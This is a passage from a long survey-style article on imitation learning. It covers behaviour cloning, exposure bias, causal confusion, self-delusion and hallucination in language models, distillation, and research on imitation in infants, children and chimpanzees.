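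*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) uses these results to explain two habits of robotics engineers. The first is *action chunking*, in which the policy looks at the state, plans several actions and carries them out before looking again. The robot ignores new information in the meantime, but if the system is stable by itself, the robot also has fewer chances to react wrongly. In the invented case, if the faulty push enters only once in every eight steps, the deviation grows to 1.1x, then shrinks by a tenth in each of the next seven steps and ends at 0.53x. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in stable systems, without any change to the demonstrations. Many robot arms are stable in this way because the policy only chooses a target position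 and a fast low-level controller steers the arm towards it.

Unstable systems need different data, which the second practice, *noise injection*, provides. Engineers add small random disturbances to the expert's actions while recording, so the demonstrations include deviations and the expert's responses to them. In the invented case, a few recordings with x slightly above or below zero would be enough to expose the faulty push. Zhang and colleagues prove that this also prevents errors from growing exponentially. On a simulated running robot, noise injection worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert, and on a simulated humanoid it was more reliable than DAgger. The expert therefore doesn't have to label the learner's own mistakes, as long as the recordings contain enough similar mistakes.

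### When correct prefixes are the problem

In all these arguments, training on correct examples is sound and the trouble comes later. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, by Bachmann and Nagarajan, describes a task on which the training itself fails. The model receives a map, written as a shuffled list of connections, in which several paths of numbered points lead out from a central point. It also receives the number of the point at the end of one path, and must write out the route to it from the centre.

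The route is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because only one connection leads into each point. Writing it forwards is hard because the first step requires knowing which path ends at the goal. Under teacher forcing, the model is given the correct route so far whenever it predicts the next point. From the second step onwards, it can look up the one connection leading out of the previous point, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues.

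Once the model has learned the cheat, only the first step can still train it to plan. Learning from that single token is hard, because the model would have to discover the entire backwards search all at once before its predictions improved. In the experiments, models trained on 200,000 maps until they fitted every example. On new maps of the same shape, they found the goal about as often as random guessing would, or one time in five when there were five paths. Both transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, failed in this way. When the experimenters supplied a random first step, nearly all the models followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

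Two experiments that changed the training support this explanation. In one, the target was the same route written backwards, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. In the other, Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the correct route during training, so the model had to predict every point from the map alone. Most models then couldn't fit even the training examples, but for some of the easier types of map, they learned to solve new maps as well.

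The model is already guessing at the first token, so accumulated mistakes don't cause this failure. A checker could reject wrong paths and make the model try again. That would work tolerably for one choice among five, but ten such choices in a row would give almost ten million combinations to try. Letting the model write out its working first is more promising, because it could then trace the route back from the goal before answering. It would still have to learn to produce such working, either from training examples or in some other way, and most finished text leaves the working out.

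Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a much more encouraging result about the same training objective. Their result concerns tests that read the beginning of a real document and then k more tokens, and must decide whether those tokens come from the document or from a model. Minimising the next-token loss produces a model whose tokens no test below a chosen size can reliably distinguish from the document's. The required network size depends on k, on the size of the tests and on the limit set on their success, but not on the length of the document.

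The proof uses any successful test to improve the model. Suppose a test flags the model's continuations more often than real ones, by a margin of α. Making the flagged continuations less probable would lower the average loss per token by at least α²/4k, where k is the window length in tokens. For a margin of 0.1 and windows of 100 tokens, that is 0.000025 nats. A slightly larger network could include this correction. So if enlarging and retraining the network no longer lowers the loss by that much, no such test can exist, and the developers don't need to know what the tests are to conclude this.

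The theorem assumes that training finds the network with the lowest possible loss. Ordinary training doesn't do this on the path-finding task, even though a better network exists. The trained model guesses among five paths and has a loss of 1.61 nats on the first step, while a model that searched backwards would have almost none. The theorem also concerns recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time into a fixed working memory, and the computing time in its guarantee grows exponentially with k. Every test begins with text from a real document, so the result covers the next k tokens after a human prefix, but not directly what happens once a model has been continuing its own writing for many pages.

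### Does exposure bias matter in practice?

Language models train on prefixes written by humans, but in use they continue prefixes they generated themselves. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. Sokolov notes that some have suspected it of causing hallucinations in machine translation. It also inspired new training methods such as scheduled sampling, in which the training program sometimes replaces the correct previous token with one the model has chosen. This resembles DAgger, except that no expert supplies a new label. Suppose the original text is "She takes her coffee with milk and sugar", and the model's choice of "no" replaces "milk". The prefix is now "She takes her coffee with no", but the target is still "and", so the model trains on a continuation that no competent writer would produce.

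Jiang and colleagues cite papers from 2015 to 2022 that disagree about whether exposure bias matters in practice and whether modified objectives help. The dispute is hard to settle because several faults can make long texts deteriorate. Early mistakes may lead the model into contexts unlike its training data, the log loss may have made it fit rare cases at the expense of common ones, or it may never have learned to plan. To isolate exposure bias, an experimenter would have to compare the quality of the model's next few sentences after a human prefix and after one of its own, matched for length and subject. A large gap would point to exposure bias, while equally poor sentences would point to a fault in what the model had learned. Reinforcement learning, which now usually follows imitation, reduces the mismatch between training and use in any case, because the model trains on text it has written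 itself.

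## Does copying an action also copy the reason for it?

A demonstration records what someone did and what was in view at the time, but not which part of the view made them do it. A cloned policy learns to depend on whatever best predicts the action, which may be the demonstrator's reason or something that merely accompanied it. If the reason is missing from the recording, even a perfect copy can only guess at the right action. Many of the false statements that language models produce are guesses of this kind.

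### The brake light

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. In the recordings the light is on during almost every moment of braking, so the first network can predict braking from the light alone. On the road the light stays off until the network itself brakes, so it fails to stop for a pedestrian. The network with less information has to rely on the pedestrian, and drives well. Researchers call the first network's fault *causal confusion*.

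Training doesn't correct this problem. Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps, and the driver brakes ten times for ten steps each. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only on the 20 steps where braking starts or stops, so it matches the driver on 98 per cent of steps. But if the policy drives the car itself and starts with the brake off, it never brakes. Testing it on new recordings would not expose the problem, because a person chose the previous action in those too.

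de Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks, including a one-legged hopping robot and the video game Pong. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave some of them the expert's previous action as an extra input. In the video games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on fresh demonstrations. When they acted for themselves, those without the extra input approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Those with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the networks with the extra input were better at predicting the expert and worse at playing.

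The paper also reprints results by Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on fresh recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied widely, but every measure of actual driving favours the policy that predicted the driver less well.

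The recordings can't show which inputs matter, so de Haan and colleagues collect more information by experiment. They train one network while hiding random subsets of its inputs, so that it learns a policy for every subset. Then they run some of these policies in the task, record the scores, and estimate how much each input helps or harms. On the two simplest tasks, the method found the right inputs after tens of runs. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the printed number. An expert's answers can replace the scores. On the simple tasks, this took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands for the hopping robot, but expert answers did not help on the video games.

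### Repeating the last action

Later researchers found the same behaviour in realistic settings. *MOON* (2026), a paper on robots that navigate by following instructions, describes two well-known cases. In the *copycat problem*, a policy given its recent history predicts the expert's previous action instead of the next one. In the *inertia problem*, a driving policy given its own speed learns that a stopped car tends to stay stopped, and fails to pull away.

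Most remedies make the previous action harder to exploit. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes one that hides the car's past positions in half the training examples, and another that penalises the network for retaining information about past actions. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where the demonstrator was looking, as direct evidence of what mattered to them. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each case has so far needed its own fix or expensive queries to an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on another. The same survey mentions robot policies that associate actions with the camera's viewpoint and ignore the spoken or written instruction.

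Researchers still dispute whether causal confusion is the right diagnosis. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained policies for a simulated robot arm on an endless supply of fresh demonstrations, which rules out a shortage of data as the cause. Policies that saw recent history fitted the demonstrations better but could still perform worse. Park and Levine suggest that the policy may be copying its previous action, or that a longer input may have more ways to differ from what the policy saw in training. *MOON* provides evidence for the second explanation, at least in navigation. It replaced the history with copies of the current image or with random noise, neither of which reveals what the robot did before, and most of the harm remained.

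Another of Park and Levine's experiments shows that the loss is a poor guide to what a policy relies on. They multiplied some of the arm's position readings by 10 or by 0.1, which changes their prominence but not their information. The resulting policies had almost the same training and validation losses as one another, but their success at the task differed substantially.

Language models can behave similarly. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that use software by writing commands, known as calls. On the test items, a failed call was never the model's most likely next output before it appeared in the context. After the model had seen the call fail, that call was the most likely output on a large fraction of the items. The correct call also became more probable, since it usually differs from the failed one by a single detail, but the failed call's probability rose more.

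### Two rooms and one prize

In the driving example, the imitator could at least see the real reason for braking. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when the expert knows something the imitator never sees. Its example has a prize in one of two boxes, and it works equally well as a text about two rooms.

Suppose each training text describes a game in which a prize is equally likely to be in the left or the right room. The author knows which, writes "The prize is in the left room" or "The prize is in the right room", opens that door and finds the prize. No text mentions how the author knew. A model trained on any number of these texts gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, which is the best possible prediction. Once it has read an author's "left", it should expect the prize behind the left door with probability 1, because every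 author who wrote "left" was correct.

When the model writes the text itself, it picks "left" at random, so the word carries no information about where the prize is. But the model predicts what comes next as if an informed author had written "left", so it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize. In a real game with two doors, that prediction would be wrong half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*.

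The correct calculation depends on who chose the word. For an author who knows the answer, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize left | author wrote "left") = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The model's own choice is equally likely wherever the prize is, so

P(prize left | do(write "left")) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

The first line *conditions* on an action, treating it as evidence about what whoever took it knew. The "do" in the second line marks an *intervention*, an action whose cause lies outside the situation that would normally produce it, so the action is evidence about its effects but not about its usual causes.

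Rats appear to distinguish between observing an event and causing it. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) describes an experiment in which rats learned that a light led to both a noise and food. They searched for food after hearing the noise alone, but searched less when they had produced it themselves by pressing a lever. This fits the idea that they treated a noise they had caused as weaker evidence of food, though it doesn't prove that rats plan interventions.

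The model in the two-room game reproduces the authors' distribution of texts exactly, so its Hellinger distance from that distribution is zero. Foster and colleagues' guarantee still holds, because it covers only scores that depend on the text, and the prize's real location is outside the text. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that cloning matches an expert's performance if no unobserved factor influences both the expert's actions and their results, and if the policy's inputs contain enough information.

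Self-delusion can also outweigh contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulate a gambling task with five levers, where the best pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows the best lever and pulls it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose an imitator that doesn't know the best lever pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. That loss is three times as likely if lever 3 is a poor one. But if the imitator treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull counts six to one in favour of lever 3. Together, the pull and the loss double the odds that lever 3 is the best. In three runs of twenty pulls each, this imitator settled on a poor lever twice. When the calculation counted only the payouts, all three runs ended on the best lever.

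Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that avoids the mistake. The machine predicts the expert's next action, takes an action of its own, and only then learns what the expert would have done. This resembles DAgger, but DAgger helps less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas hidden knowledge misleads even a learner that predicts perfectly. Recordings alone aren't enough for this training, because once the machine acts differently from the expert, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. The danger is small when the context already reveals what the expert knew, as when a model has read "the porter saw the prize in the left room".

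### Invented facts

Someone writing an obituary usually knows when its subject was born, but a language model completing the same text may not have that information. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. People seldom write about a birthday they don't know, so human text contains many confident dates and few admissions of ignorance. A model that copies this pattern states a date in the same confident form whether or not it has the information.

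Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to such errors even if every training text is true. For arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, they use Alan Turing's rule that the share of a sample made up of items that occur only once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 statements of birthdays, and 2,000 of them concern people it mentions only once. About 20 per cent of further statements would then concern people whose birthdays are not in the corpus. A model that states birthdays as readily as its sources do will also make about 20 per cent of its statements about such people. Nearly all of those statements will be false, since 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

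The model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but its answers would then no longer match the proportions in its training text, and its log loss would be higher. These errors therefore result from successful imitation. They differ from the error in the two-room game because a birthday never changes, so one more document could supply it, whereas the prize moves every time.

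The theory's definition of a fact matters too. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, treats a statement as a hallucination if the source documents could not contain it. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a sentence absent from Wikipedia, even if the sentence is true.

Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. They propose stating in each question the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 9 points, an answer that is 80 per cent likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so declining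 is better. At 95 per cent, the expected score is 0.5, so answering is better.

Human text also contains falsehoods that people believe, and imitation reproduces them. TruthfulQA, a benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans, tests for these "imitative falsehoods" with questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. In the early results that *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) summarises, about 38 per cent of answers to an ordinary prompt were truthful, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. According to Kalai and colleagues, training after pretraining has since reduced copied misconceptions.

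Today's models can answer far more questions correctly, but some still guess often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions from many professional fields and subtracts wrong answers from right ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79 per cent correct and a net score of 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions. The highest accuracy on an earlier edition of the leaderboard was 57 per cent, but Artificial Analysis has since dropped questions that had become too easy.

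Fable 5.2 therefore gave a wrong answer instead of declining on more than half of the roughly 21 questions it did not get right. The rate is 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 8 per cent for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model doesn't need wide knowledge to decline a question. But the rate doesn't measure how many questions a model can answer, so a model that refused them all would have a perfect rate.

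### What a text reveals about its writer

The two-room game gives no clue about what the author knows. Most texts contain many, and Andreas argues that a good predictor has to use them. For example, to continue an essay by someone who thinks turnips are conscious, a model needs to predict what else such a person would believe.

Andreas tested this with an invented encyclopedia. One-third of its authors believe a set of statements A, one-third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both, even where they conflict. Each of 10,000 articles lists ten statements that its author believes, with no label for the type of author. Andreas trained a small network to predict these articles. After it had read five items of an article, a linear readout of its internal activity identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set that activity to the average for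 A-type articles, 89 per cent of what the network wrote was consistent with A. The network had learned to keep each article consistent with its author's beliefs, even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself.

Real text gives similar results on a modest scale. Andreas describes a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units came to track whether a review was favourable, and predicted positive or negative ratings with 92 per cent accuracy. Setting that unit high or low made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

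TruthfulQA provides evidence about goals. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the share of truthful answers rose from 38 to 58 per cent. A prompt full of conspiracy theories reduced the share to under 20 per cent. Neither prompt contained information about the questions, so the models must already have held some true answers that they did not give by default. Andreas warns that these experiments reveal only narrow parts of beliefs and goals.

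This evidence is compatible with Ortega and colleagues' argument. A model can infer an author's opinions from five sentences that express them, but it can't infer a birthday or the location of a prize from a sentence that gives no hint of it. It may correctly infer that the author knows the answer, and then write with an expert's confidence about something it has no information on.

### Recovering the goal

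*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a method for inferring the demonstrator's goal, as young children often do when they watch an adult. It searches for a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour a good choice, then trains a policy to earn that reward. In the two-room game, a machine that had learned only that authors want the prize would still lack the author's knowledge, but it would have a reason to open one door, look inside and, if necessary, try the other.

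The same behaviour usually fits many goals. A driver who slows down near a school may care about children or about speed cameras, and if both are present, recordings of the driving won't show which. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, so a method that infers rewards from behaviour needs further assumptions to choose among them.

de Haan and colleagues' experiments include generative adversarial imitation learning, a method derived from inverse reinforcement learning. It lets the machine act and trains it until its runs resemble the expert's. On the hopping robot, the misleading extra input made no significant difference, since a policy that depended on it would produce runs unlike the expert's. The method needed about 1,500 practice runs, however, and never rose above chance on the video games.

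For language models, *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds a term to the usual next-token loss that links the value of each token to the value of what follows. The method can train on a fixed set of example answers, without the model generating new text. The paper reports clear advantages over ordinary fine-tuning, particularly in keeping answers varied while improving performance.

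Next-token prediction may already capture part of the reason for an action, because an exact prediction of the first word takes every possible ending into account. Suppose people write texts in proportion to each text's weight. If the two texts beginning with "left" have weights of 5 and 3, and the only text beginning with "right" has a weight of 2, then "left" should come first with probability 8/10. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* uses an equation from reinforcement learning to prove that every next-token model corresponds to a way of scoring whole texts, and vice versa. But the scores measure how often people write something, mistakes included, and not what they hoped to achieve. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right predictor, as Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task showed.

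Another shortcut is to specify that the run ended in success and have a predictor fill in the actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) explains why this can fail even without hidden knowledge. Suppose 90 players make a safe opening move and half of them win, while ten make a bold move that only one of them, an expert, can turn into a win. Of the 46 winners, 45 played safe, so a predictor given a win as the outcome will nearly always choose the safe move. But a player who could follow the expert's whole plan would win every time with the bold move.

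### Copying a stronger model

Developers often train a small language model on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called *distillation*. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that open models trained on ChatGPT's output picked up its style and its way of following instructions, but improved much less in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Paid human raters had trouble telling the copies from the original, despite clear differences in ability. A model can easily learn from examples to write confident, well-organised answers, but the examples may not contain the knowledge behind those answers.

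Later work shows that distillation can pass on real ability, especially when the examples include the stronger model's reasoning, as with Ishmam and Marino's web agents. But much of the training in those experiments went into style. Ishmam and Marino measured how improbable the teacher's corrections were to a student model that had already learned from the teacher's demonstrations. The corrections differed most from the student's own writing in their reasoning, and much less in their commands. The commands that corrected the mistakes made up only a few per cent of the loss, so ordinary fine-tuning mostly trained the student to reproduce unfamiliar wording.

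Their alternative starts from the student's own failed attempts. The teacher finds the first mistake and rewrites the steps from there in the student's style. Training then gives more weight to the parts of the reasoning that make the corrected command more probable. This raised the success rate by 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points over the other methods they tested, including plain behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning. The gains carried over to live websites.

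## How do people learn by imitation?

People who learn by watching others may copy the movements they see, the results those movements achieve or the goals the others seem to have. Psychologists use the word *imitation* only for copying movements. Infants and toddlers often choose which parts of an action to copy, but three- and four-year-olds also copy useless steps that chimpanzees leave out. Researchers still disagree about why children copy useless steps and whether babies can imitate from birth.

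### Copying the movement or the result

Suppose a child watches a woman crack a nut with a stone. If the child merely becomes interested in the nut, psychologists call the effect *enhancement*. If the child learns that a hard blow opens nuts and goes to find a hammer, that is *emulation*. If the child picks up a stone, grips it as the woman did and swings it the same way, that is *imitation*. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, define imitation as learning some part of the form of an act by watching it, and emulation as trying to reproduce the results of an act without its details.

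Other definitions of imitation are stricter. In 1956 the ethologist William Thorpe limited "true imitation" to acts that are new or improbable for the copier and not instinctive, so catching a yawn doesn't count. The psychologist Michael Tomasello also required the learner to understand what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, and to adopt the same method for the same purpose. A parrot that repeats "good morning" meets Thorpe's definition but probably not Tomasello's. The child psychologist David Wood coined the term "emulation" in 1988. Tomasello used it in 1990 to explain an earlier study, in which chimpanzees had learned from a demonstration that a rake brings food within reach, but used the rake in their own way.

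*Overimitation* means copying steps that plainly don't contribute to the result. *'Over-imitation'*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, applies the term only where the observer could see that the step was useless. By that definition, someone who copies every button press on an unfamiliar coffee machine isn't overimitating, because any press might matter.

### The correspondence problem

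To copy a movement, a learner has to convert what they see into a movement of their own. Researchers call this the *correspondence problem*. Copying hand movements is fairly easy to explain, since people can watch their own hands and compare. But a baby can see an adult's tongue and knows its own only by feel. *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* describes a continuing debate about how people solve the problem.

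The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded from watching his own children that they learn through experience to match other people's movements with their own. He thought babies could not copy facial expressions until the end of their first year, according to *Imitation* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. But Meltzoff and Moore (1977) reported in *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates* that babies 12 to 21 days old could already do it.

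*Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes an experiment on babies aged 12 to 17 days. An adult showed the baby a blank face for 90 seconds, then made one of three gestures four times in 15 seconds: sticking out the tongue, opening the mouth or pushing out the lips. The baby then had 20 seconds to respond. Six students watched a video of the baby without knowing which gesture it had seen, and ranked the gestures by how likely the baby was to be imitating each one. Their rankings favoured the gesture the adult had made.

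Meltzoff and Moore explained newborn imitation by what they later called *active intermodal mapping*. On this account, babies are born with a common code for how a movement looks and how it feels. A baby can therefore compare the movement of an adult's tongue, which it sees, with the movement of its own, which it feels, and adjust its attempt until the two match. Meltzoff and Moore (1997) contrast this mechanism with reflexes and conditioning, and state that newborns can copy a broad range of gestures.

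### Do newborns really imitate?

The largest test of the claim that newborns imitate found no imitation. Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, showed 106 babies eleven displays, nine by a person and two by objects, at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. The babies were no more likely to make a gesture after seeing it than after seeing something else.

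The number of displays mattered because a study with few comparisons can easily produce false evidence of imitation. Suppose a baby sticks out its tongue six times a minute while watching an adult do so, and three times a minute while watching an adult open their mouth. This looks like imitation. But if the baby also sticks out its tongue six times a minute at a smiling face, it may do so whenever it is excited. Oostenbroek and colleagues could reproduce the apparent imitation of earlier studies when they used only some of their comparisons, but not when they used all of them.

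Meltzoff and others reanalysed the same data in 2017 and found that the babies did copy tongue protrusion. They argued that the other gestures were unsuitable for testing newborns. *Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls that analysis statistically liberal and devised after the fact. It also reports that babies' "imitation" as newborns did not predict their later social behaviour, although it might have if the ability were the foundation of social understanding.

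*Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* defends the phenomenon on different grounds. It points out that most studies with negative results tested babies more than a week old, while the great majority of studies of babies in their first week found imitation. But Meltzoff and Moore's original babies were also more than a week old, so if the ability is limited to the first week, their 1977 results need another explanation.

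Vincini, Jhang and colleagues (2017), in *Neonatal Imitation*, conclude that it is still an open question whether newborns imitate. The evidence that they imitate tongue protrusion is disputed, and the evidence that they imitate a broad range of gestures is weaker still. The range matters because a general code linking sight and feeling should work for more than one gesture.

### Learning to imitate

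The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people acquire the ability to imitate through experience. In *Imitation* (2016), she takes the negative results of Oostenbroek and colleagues as evidence for this view. Her theory, *associative sequence learning*, explains the match between seeing and doing by ordinary association. According to *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations*, the link forms when someone sees an action and experiences performing a similar one.

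Babies often see an action while feeling themselves do it, which gives them many opportunities to link the two. They watch their own hands as they move them, and their parents often smile back when they smile. A learner who has formed these links for individual movements can then copy a new combination of them. For example, someone who can already match a step, a turn and a clap can copy a dance that combines them, because seeing each part calls up the corresponding movement.

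*Influence of Action-Effect Associations Acquired by Ideomotor Learning on Imitation* supports part of this account. People practised lifting an index or little finger while watching a finger lift, which was the same finger in one kind of practice and the other finger in the second. They imitated better after practising with the matching finger. Experience can therefore strengthen or weaken the link between seeing a movement and making it in people who already know how to imitate, but the experiment doesn't show that experience created the link in infancy.

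The absence of imitation at birth wouldn't settle the matter either, because an inborn mechanism could mature at six months, much as teeth appear without practice. To tell the two theories apart, researchers would need to know whether babies with more matching experience imitate earlier or better than others of the same age.

Associations also do not explain some kinds of copying. *Social learning through associative processes* describes a computational model in which a response to a situation becomes stronger only when the learner performs it. The model can reproduce several forms of social learning, but it cannot learn a new skill purely by watching. *What's Special about Human Imitation* cites experiments in which infants seem to respond to an adult's intentions or to underlying causes, neither of which they can see. An association between how a movement looks and how it feels might explain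 how a child copies it, but not why the child copies that movement and ignores another.

### Finishing what an adult failed to do

By eighteen months, children can work out what an adult was trying to do. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested 40 toddlers of that age with five specially made toys, including a dumbbell that came apart and a box with a button that set off a buzzer. Some toddlers saw an adult complete an action with each toy. Others saw the adult fail three times because a hand slipped off the dumbbell, or because the stick for pressing the button landed beside it. Of two comparison groups, one saw the adult handle the toys without trying to do the action, and the other saw no demonstration.

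Toddlers who had seen only failed attempts performed the intended action in 80 per cent of trials, compared with 76 per cent for those who had seen it completed. The figures were 20 per cent for toddlers who had seen the adult handle the toys and 24 per cent for those who had seen nothing. Toddlers who had watched the failed attempts took about five seconds to perform the action, only about a second longer than those who had watched it succeed. They seemed to do it without trial and error.

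The toddlers had not copied the movement they saw, which had failed. By the definitions above, their behaviour was closer to emulation than to imitation, although nobody had shown them the result they produced. Children of this age also copy movements. Nine of the ten toddlers who saw the adult merely handle the toys repeated at least one of those arbitrary movements, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. Only two of the other 30 toddlers made any of them.

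In a second experiment, 60 toddlers watched either a person or a mechanical device try and fail to pull the dumbbell apart. The device had pincers that slipped off the ends as fingers would. Afterwards, 60 per cent of those who had watched the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10 per cent of those who had watched the device. Meltzoff concluded that toddlers attribute goals to people but not to objects. Both groups had watched closely, so inattention doesn't explain the difference. But the experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that the groups differed because toddlers know much more about what hands can do than about what pincers can do.

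### The adult who used their forehead

Even younger children seem to consider why an adult chose a particular method. In 1988 Meltzoff reported that 14-month-olds watched an adult lean forward and switch on a light-box with the forehead, and two-thirds of them copied the action a week later. This was strange, because pressing the box by hand is easier and babies of this age can generally recognise an efficient action.

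Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) suspected that the adult's free hands were the explanation. If the adult could have used their hands and didn't, using the head might have some advantage. They repeated the experiment with 27 babies and two versions of the demonstration. When the adult's hands lay free on the table, 69 per cent of the babies later used their heads. When the adult pretended to be cold and held a blanket closed with both hands, only 21 per cent did. The blanket gave the adult an obvious reason to use their head, which didn't apply to the babies. Gergely and colleagues called this *rational imitation*. All the babies also pressed the box by hand at some point, so even those who used their heads had not forgotten that they could use their hands.

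Other researchers think the blanket simply distracted the babies. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) changed how noticeable the surroundings were in each version and found the opposite pattern. Another theory holds that babies copy an action more readily when the adult's posture resembles their own. In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) argue that the results used to support this theory have other explanations.

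A later attempt to find the effect also failed. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 63 infants in a laboratory, at home or at day care. After a delay, about half of those in the laboratory and 42 per cent of the others copied the head action, compared with 5 per cent without a demonstration. But the infants showed no sign of reasoning about the adult's hands. The evidence that babies can remember and copy an unusual action is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they judge whether it was sensible.

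### An opaque box and a clear one

Horner and Whiten tested whether chimpanzees and children imitate less when they can see how something works. They built two boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other clear. A person pushed or dragged a bolt off the top, poked a stick into the hole beneath it, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. The steps at the top did nothing because a barrier inside, visible in the clear box, kept the stick away from the reward.

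Horner and Whiten tested 12 chimpanzees aged two to six at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four in Scotland. Each watched three demonstrations before the first attempt and one more before each of the next two. They then switched to the other box. The researchers measured what share of stick insertions went into the useless top hole rather than the other hole.

| Median share of insertions into the useless hole | Opaque box | Clear box |
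|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when the box was opaque, but mostly skipped it when the box was clear. Those that began with the clear box also skipped the step on the opaque one, presumably because they remembered what they had learned. In separate tests, the same chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that could not, including when a clear barrier was in the way. They understood enough about tools to recognise the useless step.

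The children copied the useless step either way. The experimenter told them to do whatever they thought necessary and left before each attempt, so they weren't trying to please an adult in the room. Horner and Whiten thought the children could probably see that the step was useless, since other studies show that children of this age can identify irrelevant actions. They suggested that children pay more attention to what people do, while chimpanzees focus more on results, and that the children may have taken the repeated actions as intentional.

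The contrast between the species isn't absolute. The chimpanzees usually opened the door in the way they had seen, by lifting or sliding it, although either method worked. They were also watching a member of another species, whereas the children were watching their own. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* describes experiments in which researchers taught apes to copy body movements on request. The apes could then copy new movements, though less accurately than children. It also describes a young chimpanzee that made nut-cracking movements while watching an older one, but had neither a hammer nor a nut, so it could not have been trying to crack one.

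### Why children copy useless steps

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) proposed in *The hidden structure of overimitation* that children copy useless steps because they come to believe the steps are necessary. Some of how most tools work is hidden, so it is usually sensible to assume that an adult's deliberate actions have a purpose. On this account, children make the assumption so automatically that they apply it even when they can see that an action does nothing.

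Lyons and colleagues first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless actions. An experimenter might tap a jar with a feather, unscrew the lid and take out a toy dinosaur, then ask which actions had been necessary. The experimenter praised children for saying that the feather was silly. The experimenter then opened an unfamiliar, mostly transparent puzzle object using both useful and useless steps, and left each child alone with it.

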